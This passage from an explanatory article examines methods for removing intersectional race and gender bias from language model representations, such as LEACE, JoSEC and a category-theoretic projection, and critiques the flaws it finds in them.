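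Across three data sets, the demographic parity gap narrowed in eight of nine cases. It grew only for Llama's predictions of credit risk, from 5.0 points to 11.8.

So a stereotype inside a model can contribute to unfair decisions without being their main cause. The models may also have relearned a similar pattern during fine-tuning, since the records state each person's sex. Karvonen and Marks avoided that problem by editing the vectors as the model made each decision. Arzaghi and colleagues studied only binary gender, so their results don't show what happens to groups defined by more than one trait.

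### Why two edits may miss an interaction

In a hypothetical case, four equally large groups have vectors with three coordinates. The first is 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. The second is 1 for women and −1 for men. The third is the product of the first two, like the coordinate that separate adversaries would miss in the earlier example.

| Group | Original vector | After editing race and sex | After LEACE with a combined label |
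|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Black men | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| White women | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| White men | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The third coordinate averages 0 for Black people, white people, women and men. Comparing Black with white people therefore gives the direction (1, 0, 0), and comparing women with men gives (0, 1, 0). Shifting the first two coordinates to neutral leaves the third unchanged, as does applying LEACE to race and then to sex. A linear classifier can still use the third coordinate to favour Black men and white women over Black women and white men.

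A combined label solves the problem. LEACE accepts labels with any number of values, and with these four groups it removes all three directions. An engineer could also find the missing direction by applying the earlier interaction formula to the groups' average vectors $m$:

$$m_{BW} - m_{WW} - m_{BM} + m_{WM} = (0, 0, 4)$$

Editing the representations gets harder as attributes are added. Separating every combination of $k$ two-valued attributes can take up to $2^k - 1$ directions, which is 31 for five attributes and 1,023 for ten, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors. Small groups are less of an obstacle here, since the directions can come from synthetic texts.

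Separate edits for race and sex, like separate adversaries, may be enough if the model combines the two only in a later layer. But a first name such as Lakisha signals both at once, and a model might represent the combination as soon as it processes the name. The hiring results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Testing an edited model for interactions would help, and *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) presents a suitable method. It estimates a separate effect for every attribute value, then checks whether combined groups depart from the sum of those effects. Many audits instead flag any combination that fares worse than each of its attributes alone, so they would also flag purely additive disadvantages.

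### A direction for combined groups

Word lists for combined groups are scarce, so Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, tried to do without them. Their method, JoSEC, starts with a few directions for each attribute, which come from ordinary word lists for gender, race and religion. It then looks for the one direction that lies closest to all of these sets:

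$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \sum_k (u \cdot v_{ik})^2$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the $k$-th direction for attribute $i$. Finally, it deletes $\hat{u}$ from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

The "nonlinear" in the title refers to how the attributes' directions relate to each other, but the edit itself is linear. It deletes a single direction, which is always a mixture of the single-attribute directions. In the three-coordinate example, that direction would lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so the interaction in the third would remain.

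The researchers tested JoSEC on older, static word vectors, trained on 56 million sentences from Reddit. It weakened links between names such as "Aisha" and stereotyped words such as "aggressive" more than any rival method, including one that used hand-made lists for combined groups. Simply adding or averaging the attributes' directions increased the bias.

That last comparison may be unfair to the simpler methods. A sum and an average point in the same direction, so deleting either should have the same effect. The two gave different results, probably because the researchers didn't rescale them to length 1. If a direction has length 2, their deletion formula subtracts four times as much as it should.

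JoSEC also made little difference to decisions. When a toxic-comment classifier used the edited vectors, its total gap in error rates fell from 1.27 to 1.22 for gender and rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for race. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) pairs gender terms with race terms to represent combined groups, so 40 of each would give 1,600 compound identities. It too uses static word vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about chat models.

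### The category-theoretic proposal

Ranjan and colleagues base the first half of their remedy on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. A functor maps one system of objects and arrows to another while preserving its structure. Here, the objects are concepts such as "woman" and "nurse", the arrows are the model's associations, and the functor maps both "man" and "woman" to "person".

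In practice, the functor is a matrix $P$ that projects vectors into fewer dimensions. Ranjan and colleagues choose it, subject to $PP^\top = I$, to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{demographic pairs}} \|P(v_i - v_j)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{occupation pairs}} \|P(v_k - v_l)\|^2$$

Minimising the first sum pulls demographic concepts together. The second sum is supposed to preserve the differences between occupations, but the plus sign means that minimising the formula shrinks them too. Suppose "man" and "woman" differ only in the first coordinate, "doctor" and "nurse" differ only in the second, and all four words agree in the third. If $P$ keeps one dimension, the minimum is at the third, where a doctor and a nurse are identical. With a minus sign, the minimum would be at the second.

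(There is another slip. The paper defines an association as a single number, then multiplies it by $P$ on the left and $P^\top$ on the right. Since $PP^\top = I$, this leaves the strength of the association unchanged.)

These errors look fixable, but the corrected method would still be a linear projection and would have the same difficulty with interactions. Ranjan and colleagues suggest handling combined groups by merging several functors through a construction called a colimit, but they give no formula for it. A simpler option would be to include "Black woman" and "white man" among the demographic concepts, much like using a combined label in LEACE.

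Ranjan and colleagues also write that category-theoretic architectures reduce gender stereotyping in occupation predictions by 72% compared with conventional adversarial training. They cite two papers for this. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) delete a gender direction from word vectors, and Zhao and colleagues (2018) study gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Neither paper tested a category-theoretic method, so the 72% figure has no visible support. Ranjan and colleagues describe metrics and test sets for their own system but give no measured results.

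They object that existing edits to a model's components don't work on closed systems such as GPT-4, but their own projection has the same limitation because it needs access to the model's vectors.

Retrieval, the other half of the proposal, avoids this problem by adding outside documents to the model's input. For a question about nursing, the system might fetch articles about male leaders in the profession. This could help when a document directly contradicts a stereotype. But someone has to choose the documents, and material about women and about Black workers may include little about Black women. Ranjan and colleagues cite a study in which retrieval made an aligned model less fair, even though the researchers had removed some of the openly prejudiced texts.
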